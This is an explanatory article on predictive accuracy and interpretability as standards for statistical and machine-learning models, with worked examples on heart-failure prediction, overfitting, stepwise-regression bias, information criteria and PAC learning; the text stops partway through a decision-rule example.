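# Predictive accuracy and interpretability as standards for a correct model in statistics and machine learning

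## What a fitted model is and what one can want from it

In statistics and machine learning, a model is a rule that relates some measured quantities to another quantity, such as a patient's blood tests to their survival or today's weather to tomorrow's ozone level. Analysts rarely know the rule in advance, so they choose its general form and then fit it, which means using recorded cases to estimate the numbers in the rule.

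Two common standards for judging a fitted model are predictive accuracy and interpretability. A model is accurate if it seldom errs on cases that were not used to fit it. It is interpretable if a person can read it as an account of how the quantities are related. Statisticians long relied on interpretability, along with their own judgement and various checks of fit, while machine learning researchers used accuracy as their standard. The difference became an open dispute when Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, urged his fellow statisticians to put accuracy first.

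### A rule for heart patients

In 2015 two hospitals in Faisalabad, Pakistan, collected the records of 299 patients with advanced heart failure. During a follow-up that averaged 130 days, 96 of them died. In *Machine learning can predict survival of patients with heart failure*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) used eleven facts about each patient, including age, sex, smoking and several blood test results, to try to predict who died. The eleven facts are the inputs, which statisticians also call predictor variables and machine-learning researchers call features. The output is whether the patient died.

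Two of the inputs, ejection fraction and serum creatinine, provide much of the predictive power. Ejection fraction is the percentage of blood that the left ventricle pumps out at each beat. Serum creatinine is a waste product in the blood, and a high level may indicate failing kidneys. The patients who died had an average ejection fraction of 33%, compared with 40% for the survivors, and an average creatinine level of 1.84 milligrams per decilitre, compared with 1.19.

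A simple model for these patients could predict death if *a* + *b* × creatinine − *c* × ejection fraction is above zero. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* are its parameters, and fitting the model means choosing values for them that suit the 299 records. Another kind of model is the decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions (is the ejection fraction below 30%?) that ends in a prediction. Fitting a tree means choosing which questions to ask, in what order and with what cut-offs.

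No choice of parameters will predict every patient's outcome correctly, because two patients with the same readings can die at very different times, one within a month of discharge and the other years later. Breiman attributes this variation to the many unmeasured variables, whose combined effect statisticians call noise.

### Training error, expected error and overfitting

Comparing models requires a loss, a number that measures how bad a single prediction is. For a yes-or-no output, the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so failing to predict a death counts the same as a false alarm. For a numerical output, it is usually the squared difference between the prediction and the truth.

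Write *f* for the model, *x* for a case's inputs, *y* for its output and *L* for the loss. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the standard formulas for the two averages that matter. The training error is the average loss on the *N* cases that the analyst used for fitting:

$$\text{training error}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

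The expected error, which other authors call risk or generalization error, is the average loss over all the cases that the source of the data could produce:

$$\text{expected error}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, f(X)\big)\big]$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, the expected error is the probability of a wrong prediction for the next patient. Nobody can compute it, because that would require having all the cases. The training error requires only the 299 patients in the data. For example, a model that predicts survival for everybody is wrong for 96 of them, so its training error is 32.1%.

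The average loss on a sample is a reasonable estimate of the expected error for a single model fixed in advance, but not for a model fitted to that sample. Hosking, Pednault and Sudan explain in *A statistical perspective on data mining* that the average loss may fall below the expected error by chance, and that an analyst who searches many models for the lowest average loss also favours those for which this has happened. The effect grows with the freedom of the search. This is called overfitting, where the model follows noise in the training data as if it were pattern and the training error then understates the expected error.

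A made-up example shows the size of the effect. The true rule is *y* = *x*, and noise adds or subtracts 1 at random. Ten cases, at *x* = 1 to 10, have the outputs 2, 3, 2, 3, 6, 5, 8, 9, 8 and 11. The best-fitting straight line is *y* = *x* + 0.2, which misses each point by about 1. A polynomial of degree nine has ten parameters, enough to pass through all ten points exactly. An eleventh case, at *x* = 9.5, has an output of 10.5. The line predicts 9.7. The polynomial predicts 15.6, although its values at *x* = 9 and *x* = 10 are 8 and 11.

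| | Straight line | Degree-nine curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error on the ten training points | 0.96 | 0 |
| Prediction at *x* = 9.5, where the output is 10.5 | 9.7 | 15.6 |
| Squared error on that eleventh point | 0.64 | 26.5 |
| Expected squared error at *x* = 9.5, over fresh noise | 1.29 | 38.7 |

A single new point, however, is weak evidence of which model predicts better. If the eleventh case had fallen at *x* = 5.5, the curve would have passed almost exactly through the true value of 5.5, closer than the line's 5.7. This is why the definition of expected error averages over cases. The last row of the table also averages over the noise. It gives the average squared error at *x* = 9.5 if we drew new noise many times, refitted both models each time and predicted a new output.

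For squared loss, this average splits into three parts, which Baygin and colleagues set out:

$$\text{expected squared error at } x = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The noise term is the scatter of the outputs, here 1, and no model's expected error can be lower. Bias is the distance between the truth and the model's average prediction over many refittings. Variance measures how much the prediction varies from one refitting to the next. Neither model in the example has any bias, because the true rule is a straight line and a degree-nine polynomial can also be straight. Their errors differ only in variance, which is 0.29 for the line and 37.7 for the polynomial. If the true rule had been strongly curved, the line would have had high bias, which statisticians call underfitting.

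*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) uses a degree-nine polynomial to show how increasing the number of training points from 15 to 100 counters overfitting. An exact fit does not always lead to large errors, either. In *Double Descent*, Trefethen (2026) fitted polynomials of rising degree to 51 evenly spaced, noiseless samples of a smooth function. At degree 50, where the polynomial first passes through every sample, its largest error exceeded ten million. Beyond that degree, infinitely many polynomials fit the samples exactly, and a standard numerical method that picks a well-behaved one brought the error down again, though the fit was never very close. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) describe how deep neural networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, which classical theory does not explain. A training error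 of zero therefore does not show whether the expected error is high or low.

### Testing on cases kept back

The remedy is to keep some cases, the test set, out of the fitting and compute the average loss on those alone. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) notes that for a model fixed beforehand, this average is an unbiased estimate of the expected error, meaning that it is right on average, whatever the size of the test set. An estimate from a small test set can still be imprecise.

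Chicco and Jurman fitted each method on 239 of their patients, drawn at random, and tested it on the other 60, repeating the random split a hundred times. A method that uses a single input correctly predicted the outcomes of 72.9% of the test patients on average. A random forest, which grows many decision trees on varied versions of the data and takes the majority of their predictions, was correct for 74.0%. That difference is less than one patient in a test set of 60, and the chance error in the score from any one such set is nearly six percentage points. More complex methods did not always predict better, either. The nearest-neighbour method, which bases its prediction on the outcomes of the most similar patients on record, was correct for 62.4%, worse than predicting survival for everybody.

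Some methods have settings that the analyst must tune, such as how many neighbours to consult. For these methods, Chicco and Jurman split the data into three parts: 179 patients for fitting, 60 for choosing the settings and 60 for the final test. The final test needs separate patients because choosing settings by their score is a kind of fitting. If an analyst tries fifty settings on the same 60 patients and reports the best result, that result partly reflects luck.

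What counts as a case also matters. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 stretches of brain recording from 30 people. If the model is meant for new people, the sample size is 30, and each person's recordings must all go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the model can score well by recognizing people from the training set.

Setting aside a fifth of a small data set for testing leaves noticeably less data for fitting. Cross-validation avoids this loss by using every case for both, at different times. One could divide the heart patients into ten groups of about thirty, fit the model on nine groups and predict the outcomes in the tenth. Repeating this with each group left out in turn gives every patient one prediction from a model fitted without that patient. The average of the 299 losses is the cross-validation estimate.

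Strictly speaking, the estimate measures the fitting procedure, since ten slightly different models contributed to it. Each model used only nine tenths of the data, so the estimate tends to be slightly pessimistic for the final model, which uses all of it. The ten scores are not independent, because the training sets overlap, and Baygin and colleagues warn against treating their spread as a margin of error.

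### Prediction, information and the word "interpretable"

All of this machinery is for making good predictions. Breiman names two goals in analyzing data, prediction and information. Prediction means being able to state the outputs for future inputs, and information means learning something about how nature connects the inputs to the outputs. Hosking and colleagues make much the same distinction between "generalization" and "explanation".

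A hospital that must decide which heart patients to call back early needs predictions. A cardiologist who wonders whether failing kidneys contribute to these deaths wants information. Chicco and Jurman went after both. They ranked the inputs by several methods, found creatinine and ejection fraction at the top, and then built a random forest on those two alone. On a score that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guesswork, it reached 0.418, against 0.384 for the forest with all eleven inputs. (The comparison is a rough one, since the two experiments split the patients differently.)

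The information gained here is more limited than it looks, although the two goals seem compatible. A high creatinine reading may predict death because it is a sign of bad kidneys, but the prediction doesn't show that a drug which lowered the reading would save anyone. Lipton (2016) makes the general point in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that methods that only minimize error find associations, and that an unmeasured cause may be responsible for both of the associated variables.

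People who want information usually ask for an interpretable model, meaning one whose parts a person can read and relate to the subject matter. But people use "interpretable" in at least three senses. Lipton found that authors seldom defined the word and meant different things by it, and ten years later *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined.

An interpretable model may be short enough for a person to understand as a whole and work through by hand. Doctors use such a model for pneumonia, the CRB-65 score, which gives one point each for mental confusion, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. In *New perspectives on community-acquired pneumonia in 388 406 patients*, 2.4% of the patients with no points died in hospital, compared with 13.4% of those with one or two points and 34.4% of those who had three or four points or needed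 a ventilator on admission.

"Interpretable" may also mean that each part of a model makes sense on its own. In a regression equation, every input has a coefficient, the number the equation multiplies it by, and one can read the coefficients one at a time. An equation with five hundred inputs is interpretable in this sense but not in the first, because nobody can hold the whole equation in mind. Lipton observes that a deep enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

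The third meaning, which matters most to scientists, is agreement with a known mechanism. Ejection fraction belongs in a model of heart failure because a weak heart pumps less blood, and a physicist will prefer an equation whose form follows from a law. A model can have readable coefficients without agreeing with the mechanism. In Lipton's example, the coefficient linking flu vaccination to the risk of flu can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Both versions are easy to read, but a reader who took the coefficient as the effect of the vaccine would draw opposite conclusions from them.

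A short, plain rule can still mislead. Lipton describes a case from the work of the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues, in which a model fitted to hospital records gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, but it arose because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed less treatment would have withheld the care that kept those patients alive.

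In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) concludes that whether such a model is correct depends on its use. He says a pneumonia model with patterns like these is good for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get, but needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose treatments. Suppose someone repairs the model so that asthma raises the predicted risk, and the repaired model errs slightly more often on held-out patients from the same hospitals. Which of the two models is correct, and by what standard?

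## How statisticians chose models by interpretation, judgement and checks of fit

For most of the twentieth century, statisticians usually proposed a random process that could have produced the records, fitted it, looked for signs that it was wrong and revised it until they found none. Hosking and colleagues describe this practice as a repeated cycle of specification, estimation and checking. A statistician choosing between two models like these would not have compared their errors on held-out patients.

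### The classical cycle

To specify a model is to write down a probability distribution for the data. In regression this usually takes the form

$$y = f(x) + e$$

where *f* has a known form with a few unknown parameters, and *e* is noise with an average of zero and an assumed distribution, often the normal one. (Breiman's name for this is a data model.) The analyst may get the form from plotting the data, from earlier analyses of similar data, or from a scientific theory.

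Estimation usually means maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. If the noise is normal with constant variance, these values also minimize the sum of squared errors, so a machine-learning researcher might get the same estimates. The classical analyst also computes a confidence interval for each parameter to show how precise the estimate is. Across many repeated samples, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value, but only if the specified model is correct.

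The analyst therefore checks the model for overfitting and underfitting. If the interval for a coefficient includes zero, a simpler equation without that input will usually do, which protects against overfitting. Goodness-of-fit tests protect against underfitting. Each test computes a statistic that has a known distribution if the model is right, so an extreme value is evidence against the model. Breiman later objected that such tests reject a linear model only when it fits very badly. Analysts also plot the residuals, the differences between the actual and fitted outputs, because any visible pattern in them is structure the model has missed. The same plots reveal outliers and single cases that strongly influence the fitted equation, which the analyst then checks for copying errors.

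A data set familiar from statistics textbooks gives the diameter, height and timber volume of 31 felled black cherry trees. An analyst who starts with a plain linear equation gets

$$\text{volume} = -58.0 + 4.71 \times \text{diameter} + 0.34 \times \text{height}$$

with the diameter in inches, the height in feet and the volume in cubic feet. The equation accounts for 95% of the variation in volume, a share that statisticians call *R*². But the residuals are positive for the thinnest and the thickest trees and mostly negative in between. The equation also implies that a tree six inches across and sixty feet tall contains about minus nine cubic feet of timber.

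Geometry suggests how to revise it. The volume of a cone or a cylinder is proportional to its height times the square of its diameter. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so the analyst takes the logarithm of all three quantities and fits again:

$$\log \text{volume} = -6.63 + 1.98 \times \log \text{diameter} + 1.12 \times \log \text{height}$$

According to the geometry, the two coefficients should be 2 and 1, and both values lie well inside their confidence intervals. The residuals no longer show a curve, and the predicted volume of the small tree is now about four and a half cubic feet.

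Classical theory gave little guidance on the most important step here, the move from volume to log volume. A significance test can decide between two equations when one is the other with extra terms, but neither of the tree equations contains the other. Hosking and colleagues say that statisticians generally made such choices by subjective judgement, based on how well the models fit, how easy they are to interpret and whether they agree with known physical mechanisms. For the cherry trees, all three considerations favour the logarithms.

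### The case for relying on judgement

Defenders of this practice included David Cox and Nanny Wermuth, who set out what a statistical model should do in *Multivariate Dependencies* (1996). It should connect with what the field already knows, allow comparison with earlier studies of the same phenomenon, and suggest, or at least be consistent with, a process that might have generated the data. Each of its main parameters should have a clear meaning in the subject matter. It should describe the random variation well enough to give meaningful margins of error. It should also fit the data, though an adequate fit is enough.

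The logarithmic tree equation meets these requirements. A forester who measures spruces and finds a diameter coefficient of 2.3 can compare it with the 1.98 for cherry trees and ask whether spruce trunks taper differently. Two random forests, one fitted to each species, might predict volume just as well, but neither would have a diameter coefficient to compare.

Erich Lehmann, a leading theorist of classical statistics, asked in *Model Specification* (1990) how its founders thought people should choose models. They had written surprisingly little about it. In 1922 Ronald Fisher divided statistics into problems of specification, estimation and distribution (how estimates vary from sample to sample). He left specification to the practical statistician, who would know from experience which forms of model were likely to suit and could test the choice afterwards. Jerzy Neyman preferred models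 that start with a guess at the chance mechanism behind the data over flexible curves chosen only because they follow the data.

Lehmann developed this into a distinction between empirical and explanatory models. An empirical model guides action, often through a forecast, and requires little knowledge of the subject. An explanatory model is an attempt to understand the underlying mechanism, which requires much more knowledge. These purposes are close to prediction and information, the two goals Breiman named eleven years later, so statisticians knew the goals differ without learning it from machine learning.

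The best argument for the classical practice is that knowledge of a mechanism is evidence that the data set doesn't contain. With 31 trees, a test set of one fifth would hold six, far too few to tell which of two decent equations is better. The geometry of a cone comes from outside the sample, so a small sample doesn't weaken it. Hosking and colleagues, who sympathize with both camps, think the classical approach is most often the better choice where a fairly simple model will do and the analyst knows beforehand which variables matter, as is common in biomedical research. They cite Werner Vach and colleagues, who compared neural networks with logistic regression, the standard equation for yes-or-no outputs, and concluded that the networks' extra flexibility had not led to better estimates, because the samples were too small.

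This argument depends on having the knowledge. Nobody understands heart failure as exactly as geometry, and unemployment and divorce are understood even less. *On the history and use of some standard statistical models* (2008) states that conclusions are only as reliable as the model, that its assumptions are hard to verify, and that statistical methods produce results whether or not those assumptions hold. The chief critic of the resulting misuse was the statistician David Freedman, who challenged it in close to fifty papers and as a consultant or expert witness in more than a hundred cases. Freedman wrote that investigators in the social sciences have only vague ideas of which variables matter and choose the form of the equation for convenience or familiarity. He allowed that regression might still summarize data and make predictions, but he knew of no case in which it had succeeded as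 a way of discovering causes. His alternative was the kind of work that established smoking as a cause of lung cancer, which relied on better data, more knowledge of the subject and many studies under varying conditions.

### Stepwise regression

An analyst without a theory often has to decide which of many possible inputs belong in the equation. Each input can be included or left out, so the eleven facts about the heart patients allow 2,048 different linear equations, and twenty inputs allow more than a million. Stepwise regression selects an equation without trying them all.

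Stepwise selection relies on the *p*-value of each coefficient, which is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero if the true coefficient were zero. The procedure starts with no inputs, tries each one and adds the one with the smallest *p*-value, if that is below a threshold. It then tries the remaining inputs alongside those already chosen. After each addition, it rechecks the earlier choices and drops any whose *p*-value has risen above the threshold. It stops when there is nothing left to add or drop. In SAS, a widely used statistics package, the default threshold was 0.15 when Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010) tested the procedure in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*.

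This search produces coefficients that are too large on average. Lukacs and colleagues generated a thousand data sets of 40 cases in which one input had a true coefficient of 0.05 and seven others had no effect. When stepwise regression selected the input that had an effect, its estimated coefficient averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value.

A rough calculation for that one input gives the same figure. With 40 cases and noise of standard deviation 1, the estimates scatter around the true value of 0.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.16. An estimate has to be at least 0.23 away from zero to reach a *p*-value of 0.15, so one close to the true value never passes. About 13% of all estimates pass on the positive side, averaging 0.31, and another 4% pass on the negative side, averaging −0.29. The average of all those that pass is 0.168. Almost a quarter of them have the wrong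 sign, so an analyst who reads the coefficient as information about the world will sometimes conclude that the input lowers the output when it actually raises it.

Predictions suffer as well. Inputs that happen to line up with the noise absorb some of it, and what remains looks smaller than the real noise. Hosking and colleagues warn that the final equation can then predict badly, and say that for prediction it is often better to use all the available inputs than a stepwise selection. According to Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992), in *The problem of underestimating the residual error variance in forward stepwise regression*, the problem becomes a practical concern once there are more than a quarter as many variables as observations, and it is worse for logistic than for linear regression. (This is L. S. Freedman, not David.)

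### Freedman's columns of noise

David Freedman tested an extreme case of the problem in *A Note on Screening Regression Equations* (1983). He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers, so no column had any relation to another. He treated one column as the output and fitted a linear equation with the other fifty as inputs. He then kept the inputs whose *p*-values were below 0.25 and used only those to fit a new equation to the same 100 rows.

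Freedman ran this ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman’s paradox*, a blog post, ran it a thousand times and reported these averages:

| | All fifty inputs | Inputs that passed the screen |
|---|---|---|
| *R*² | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| *F* statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| *p*-value of the whole equation | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The *F* statistic compares the variation that the equation accounts for, per input, with the variation left over. It should be near 1 when the inputs are useless, and in the first column it is. The *R*² of 0.50 looks impressive but follows from simple counting. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, gives the expected *R*² for pure noise as

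$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{p-1}{n-1}$$

where *n* is the number of cases and *p* the number of coefficients, including the constant. Fifty useless inputs and a constant, fitted to 100 cases, should account for half the variation.

An analyst who stopped there would not be misled, because the test for the equation as a whole gives an unremarkable *p*-value. The second column is misleading because about a quarter of the inputs pass a 25% screen by luck, and they are the ones with the largest estimated coefficients. For normally distributed estimates, the largest quarter contributes about 72% of the total sum of squares. If the columns were exactly uncorrelated, the screened equation would therefore keep 72% of the original *R*², or about 0.36, with only a quarter of the inputs. The textbook's thousand runs gave around 0.37, against Alexej's 0.31. Simulations depart from the theory because columns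 of random numbers always have some chance correlation.

By the *F* test, a dozen inputs named in advance would fit this well by chance about once in a hundred times. But these inputs were chosen from fifty because they fit best on the same 100 rows, and the test does not account for the thirty-eight or so that were rejected. Freedman concluded that, with many unrelated variables and no clear prior specification, uncritical use of standard methods leads to "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power".

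Real studies usually have some inputs that matter, but selection can still pick many noise variables. Flack and Chang (1987), in *Frequency of Selecting Noise Variables in Subset Regression Analysis*, mixed genuine inputs with noise. In most of their samples, a large percentage of the selected variables was noise, particularly when there were many candidates relative to the number of observations. The selected equations also had a highly inflated adjusted *R*², a version of *R*² that corrects for the number of inputs.

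Stepwise selection also makes confidence intervals unreliable. In another simulation, Lukacs and colleagues ran stepwise regression on 40 cases with twenty inputs of pure noise and computed a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient of each input it selected. Only 41.9% of those intervals contained the true value, zero. They report that none would have done so with a selection threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.15, because an input passes the 0.05 threshold exactly when its 95% interval excludes zero.

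### What later methods repair

The simplest fix is not to search the data for a model. Babyak (2004) urges medical researchers to specify as much of the model as they can, including its inputs, before looking at the data. This is difficult because an analyst can search without running a search procedure. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, point out that someone who runs only one analysis may still have chosen its details in response to the data, and would have chosen others if the data had come out differently. The other analyses that person might have run weaken the reported *p*-value much as Freedman's unused columns do.

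If a search is unavoidable, the analyst can select inputs on one half of the cases and estimate their coefficients on the other. The estimates are then free of selection bias, but each task uses only half the data. Methods from the field of selective inference allow selection and inference on the same data, with intervals and tests that remain valid because they account for the selection rule.

Other methods control which inputs enter the model. *Covariate Selection Based on a Assumpton-free Approach to Linear Regression* (2019) changes the stepwise rule so that the best remaining input is compared with the best of an equal number of freshly generated noise columns. Freedman's screen lacked this comparison. The stricter rule can also miss real effects. In one simulation with 1,000 cases and 1,000 inputs, 60 inputs had small real effects, and the default version of the rule found two of them.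 When the procedure had to choose 60 inputs, it picked 50 of the real ones, so the default rule had missed many effects that the data could identify.

The knockoff method generates an artificial partner for each input. The partner has the same correlations with the other inputs, but no relation to the output except through them. The analyst keeps the inputs that clearly outperform their partners. This controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless variables among those selected. *Multiple Model-Free Knockoffs* (Holden and Hellton, 2018) extends the method from one set of partners to several. The extended method assumes nothing about how the output depends on the inputs, but it requires knowing the joint distribution of the inputs.

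Lukacs and colleagues prefer averaging equations to selecting one. They fit every possible equation, weight each by how well it scores on a version of Akaike's criterion (described below), and average the coefficients across equations, counting a coefficient as zero wherever its input is absent. In their noise simulation, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value about 96% of the time. For the input with a true coefficient of 0.05, the average estimate was 0.031, which is too small but much closer than the earlier 0.168.

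None of this shows an analyst which of several correlated inputs matters. *False Variable Selection Rates in Regression* (2013) estimates the share of false variables in a stepwise search. It includes a simulation where the inputs come in correlated blocks and six of the blocks contain one real input each. Stepwise selection found all six blocks but not the right input within each. This may hardly matter for prediction, since a closely correlated input predicts nearly as well, but someone who wants to know which blood test to study further would get the wrong answer.

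### Predictive criteria before machine learning

Statisticians had several ways of estimating predictive error before 1984, when Leslie Valiant's work began the computational theory of learning. Four papers published between 1973 and 1975 set out the main methods.

Colin Mallows had been circulating his criterion, *C*ₚ, since the 1960s and published an account of it in 1973. It applies to linear equations and rests on a short calculation. Take an equation with *p* coefficients, no bias and noise of variance σ². Fitting it to *n* cases brings the expected sum of squared errors on those cases down to (*n* − *p*)σ². If nature then produced new outputs for the same inputs, the expected sum of squared errors on them would be (*n* + *p*)σ². The training error is too low by 2*p*σ² in total, so one can add that amount back. Mallows also divided by the noise variance and subtracted *n*:

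$$C_p = \frac{\text{RSS}}{\hat\sigma^2} - n + 2p$$

The residual sum of squares (RSS) is the sum of squared errors on the training cases. The analyst usually estimates σ² from the equation that includes all the inputs. An equation with little bias has a *C*ₚ close to *p*.

Hirotugu Akaike's criterion, also from 1973, does the same for any model that assigns probabilities to data. The formula is

$$\text{AIC} = -2 \log L + 2k$$

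where *L* is the probability (or probability density) that the fitted model gives to the training data, and *k* is the number of parameters estimated. Minus the logarithm of a probability is itself a loss, large when the model regarded the actual outcome as unlikely. AIC estimates twice the total of this loss on a fresh data set of the same size from the same source. Fitting *k* parameters raises log *L* on the training data by about *k*/2 above what the best possible parameter values would give, and the errors in the fitted values lower it by about *k*/2 on fresh data. The gap is *k*, and doubling it gives the 2*k* in the formula. Up to a constant that is the same for every candidate, AIC also estimates twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the true one, which is why philosophers later took an interest in it.

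For linear regression with normal noise, AIC is *n* log(RSS/*n*) + 2*p*, leaving out terms that are the same for every candidate. It requires no test set and can compare models that are not nested. If statisticians had had AIC earlier, they could have used it to compare some of the models they left to judgement.

Cross-validation requires fewer assumptions. Psychologists had tested regression equations on separate samples for decades when Mervyn Stone's *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (1974) gave the idea a general form. Stone distinguished between using left-out cases to choose a predictor and using them to assess one. He showed that doing both requires leaving out a second set of cases, which plays much the same role as the separate test patients in the heart study. Seymour Geisser's *The Predictive Sample Reuse Method with Applications* (1975) independently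 developed a similar method. Geisser thought that statisticians paid too much attention to parameters, which nobody observes, and too little to predicting observable quantities.

Leaving out one case at a time would seem to require *n* separate fits, but for least squares one is enough. *Linear Model and Extensions* gives the shortcut:

$$\text{PRESS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{y_i - \hat y_i}{1 - h_{ii}}\right)^2$$

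PRESS is the sum of the squared leave-one-out errors. The number *h*ᵢᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly case *i* pulls the fitted equation towards itself. A case with a strong pull looks well fitted only because it was in the training data, and dividing its residual by 1 − *h*ᵢᵢ corrects for this.

The ten points from the earlier example, where the noise has variance 1, illustrate how the criteria work. All figures are squared errors per case.

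| | Straight line | Degree-nine curve |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.96 | 0 |
| Training error plus Mallows's correction | 1.36 | 2.00 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 1.50 | none |
| True expected error for new outputs at the same ten *x* values | 1.20 | 2.00 |

Mallows's correction selects the line, although the curve has no training error. Training error does not measure the fit between the points, where the curve can do far worse. The curve has no leave-one-out score because nine points cannot determine ten coefficients. AIC fails in this example because the curve's RSS is zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so minimizing AIC selects the curve. AIC is an approximation for samples that are large relative to the number of parameters. For smaller samples, Lukacs and colleagues use a corrected version, AICc, which adds 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1) to the penalty.

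The methods largely agree when there are many cases and few parameters. Stone proved in 1977 that leave-one-out cross-validation and AIC lead to the same choice in large samples, under suitable conditions.

Statisticians took up these tools unevenly. In 1997, Hosking and colleagues described cross-validation as known in statistics but much more widely used in data mining. They listed accuracy and generalizability as concerns of data miners, and model specification, parameter estimation and diagnostic checks as concerns of statisticians. They advised statisticians to pay more attention to predictive accuracy on data not used to fit the model, which suggests that most were not already doing so.

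AIC became a standard tool, but often as a new stopping rule for stepwise search. The stepAIC function in R, for example, adds or drops one input at a time according to the criterion. In a large sample, AIC favours adding an input when the squared ratio of its estimate to its standard error is greater than 2, which corresponds to a *p*-value below about 0.16. This is almost exactly the default threshold in SAS. Lukacs and colleagues therefore warn that a stepwise search using AIC gives similar results to one using significance tests. Akaike's penalty accounts for the number of parameters in a single model, but not for a search through many models.

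By 2024 the emphasis had moved to prediction on a new data set, which *Linear Model and Extensions* calls a dominant criterion for choosing a linear model. BIC's heavier penalty makes it better than AIC at finding the true equation when that equation is among the candidates. The book still recommends AIC, because in most statistical practice nobody can justify the assumption that the relationship is linear.

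## Learning theory's standard of low error on new cases

Computer scientists arrived at predictive accuracy as a standard by asking what a machine can learn from examples in a reasonable time. In the theory that grew out of this question, they set a target for the error on new cases and work out how many examples and computing steps are enough to reach it. They do not need an account of how the data arose.

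### Valiant's definition

People recognize a table without being able to state the procedure they use, so a programmer cannot simply write that procedure down. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) asked which recognition rules a machine could learn from examples instead. The proofs had to cover whole classes of rules rich enough for general knowledge, and the number of computing steps had to be feasible, meaning polynomial. If each object is described by *n* = 30 yes-no facts, a procedure that takes *n*² steps needs 900, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs more than a billion.

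In Valiant's setting, an object is a list of yes-no facts, and an unknown rule determines whether it is, say, an elephant. The learner receives random examples, drawn with frequencies it doesn't know, and has to produce its own rule. That rule only has to be approximately correct, since some kind of elephant may be so rare that no example of it turns up. There is also a small chance that the whole sample is unrepresentative, so the learner only has to succeed with high probability. Later writers named this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

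The usual modern version, which Hosking and colleagues give, has two parameters. The accuracy parameter ε is the largest expected error the user will accept, and the confidence parameter δ is the largest acceptable chance of ending up with a worse rule than that. A class of rules is learnable if some algorithm produces a rule *f* such that

$$\Pr\big[\text{expected error}(f) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

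for every true rule in the class, every ε and δ above zero, and every distribution of the examples. Its running time must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of variables and the size of the true rule. (Valiant used a single number *h* for both purposes, with an error of at most 1/*h* and a probability of at least 1 − 1/*h*.)

Valiant's definition allows any distribution of objects, but it assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class and that every example has the right label.

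Valiant also concluded that arguments about unnatural hypothetical situations "may be meaningless activities", because the learner's rule has to agree with the teacher's on nearly all natural inputs and what it does with unnatural ones is irrelevant. An example of such a situation is giving heart patients a drug that lowers creatinine to see whether it would save them, since the records contain few patients with failing kidneys and low creatinine.

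### How many examples are enough

For a finite class of rules, the number of examples follows from a short argument. Let *H* be the class and |*H*| the number of rules in it. Suppose the learner sees *m* independent examples and picks any rule in *H* that labels all of them correctly. At least one such rule exists because the true rule is in *H*.

Call a rule bad if its expected error is above ε. A bad rule labels a random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, so it survives all *m* examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most |*H*| bad rules, and the chance that at least one survives is no more than the sum of their individual chances:

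$$\Pr[\text{some bad rule survives}] \le |H|(1-\varepsilon)^m \le |H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

The right-hand side is at most δ if

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

With that many examples, the learner can trust any rule that fits them all, however it found the rule.

A conjunction is a rule that requires certain facts to be true and certain others to be false, such as "has a trunk, is grey and has no feathers". With 30 yes-no variables, each variable can be required to be true, required to be false or left out, which gives 3³⁰ conjunctions, about 206 trillion. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is (30 ln 3 + ln 100)/0.05 = 751.3, so 752 examples suffice, even though there are over a billion possible objects.

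Extra confidence requires few additional examples. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the number of examples from 752 to 844, whereas doubling the number of variables raises it from 752 to 1,411, and halving ε doubles it.

Finding a conjunction that fits is also easy. The learner starts with all 60 possible requirements, the positive and negative version of each variable, and removes every requirement that a positive example violates. The true requirements always remain, so the resulting rule never accepts an object it should reject. It may reject some objects it should accept, but after 752 examples it probably does so rarely. Valiant imagines a robot that has such a rule for elephants and teaches it to other robots just by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears.

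This works only if the class is limited. If *H* contained every way of labelling the billion objects, the formula would require about 15 billion examples, more than there are objects. A learner with no restriction on the rule can fit any examples but has no basis for labelling an object it hasn't seen.

### A rule that is easier to learn in another form

The modern definition does not require the learner's rule to be readable or to have the same form as the true rule, though Valiant's original version did require both rules to come from the same class. Valiant also cared about readability. He expected that practical systems would have to allow for rules in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are lists of alternatives, each a conjunction, because people find them "particularly easy" to comprehend. In 1988, Pitt and Valiant's *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* showed that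 requiring the learner's rule to have that form can make learning computationally harder.

Suppose a hospital should call back a heart patient if

(weak heart **and** failing kidneys) **or** (over 80 **and** anaemic) **or** (smoker **and** high blood pressure).

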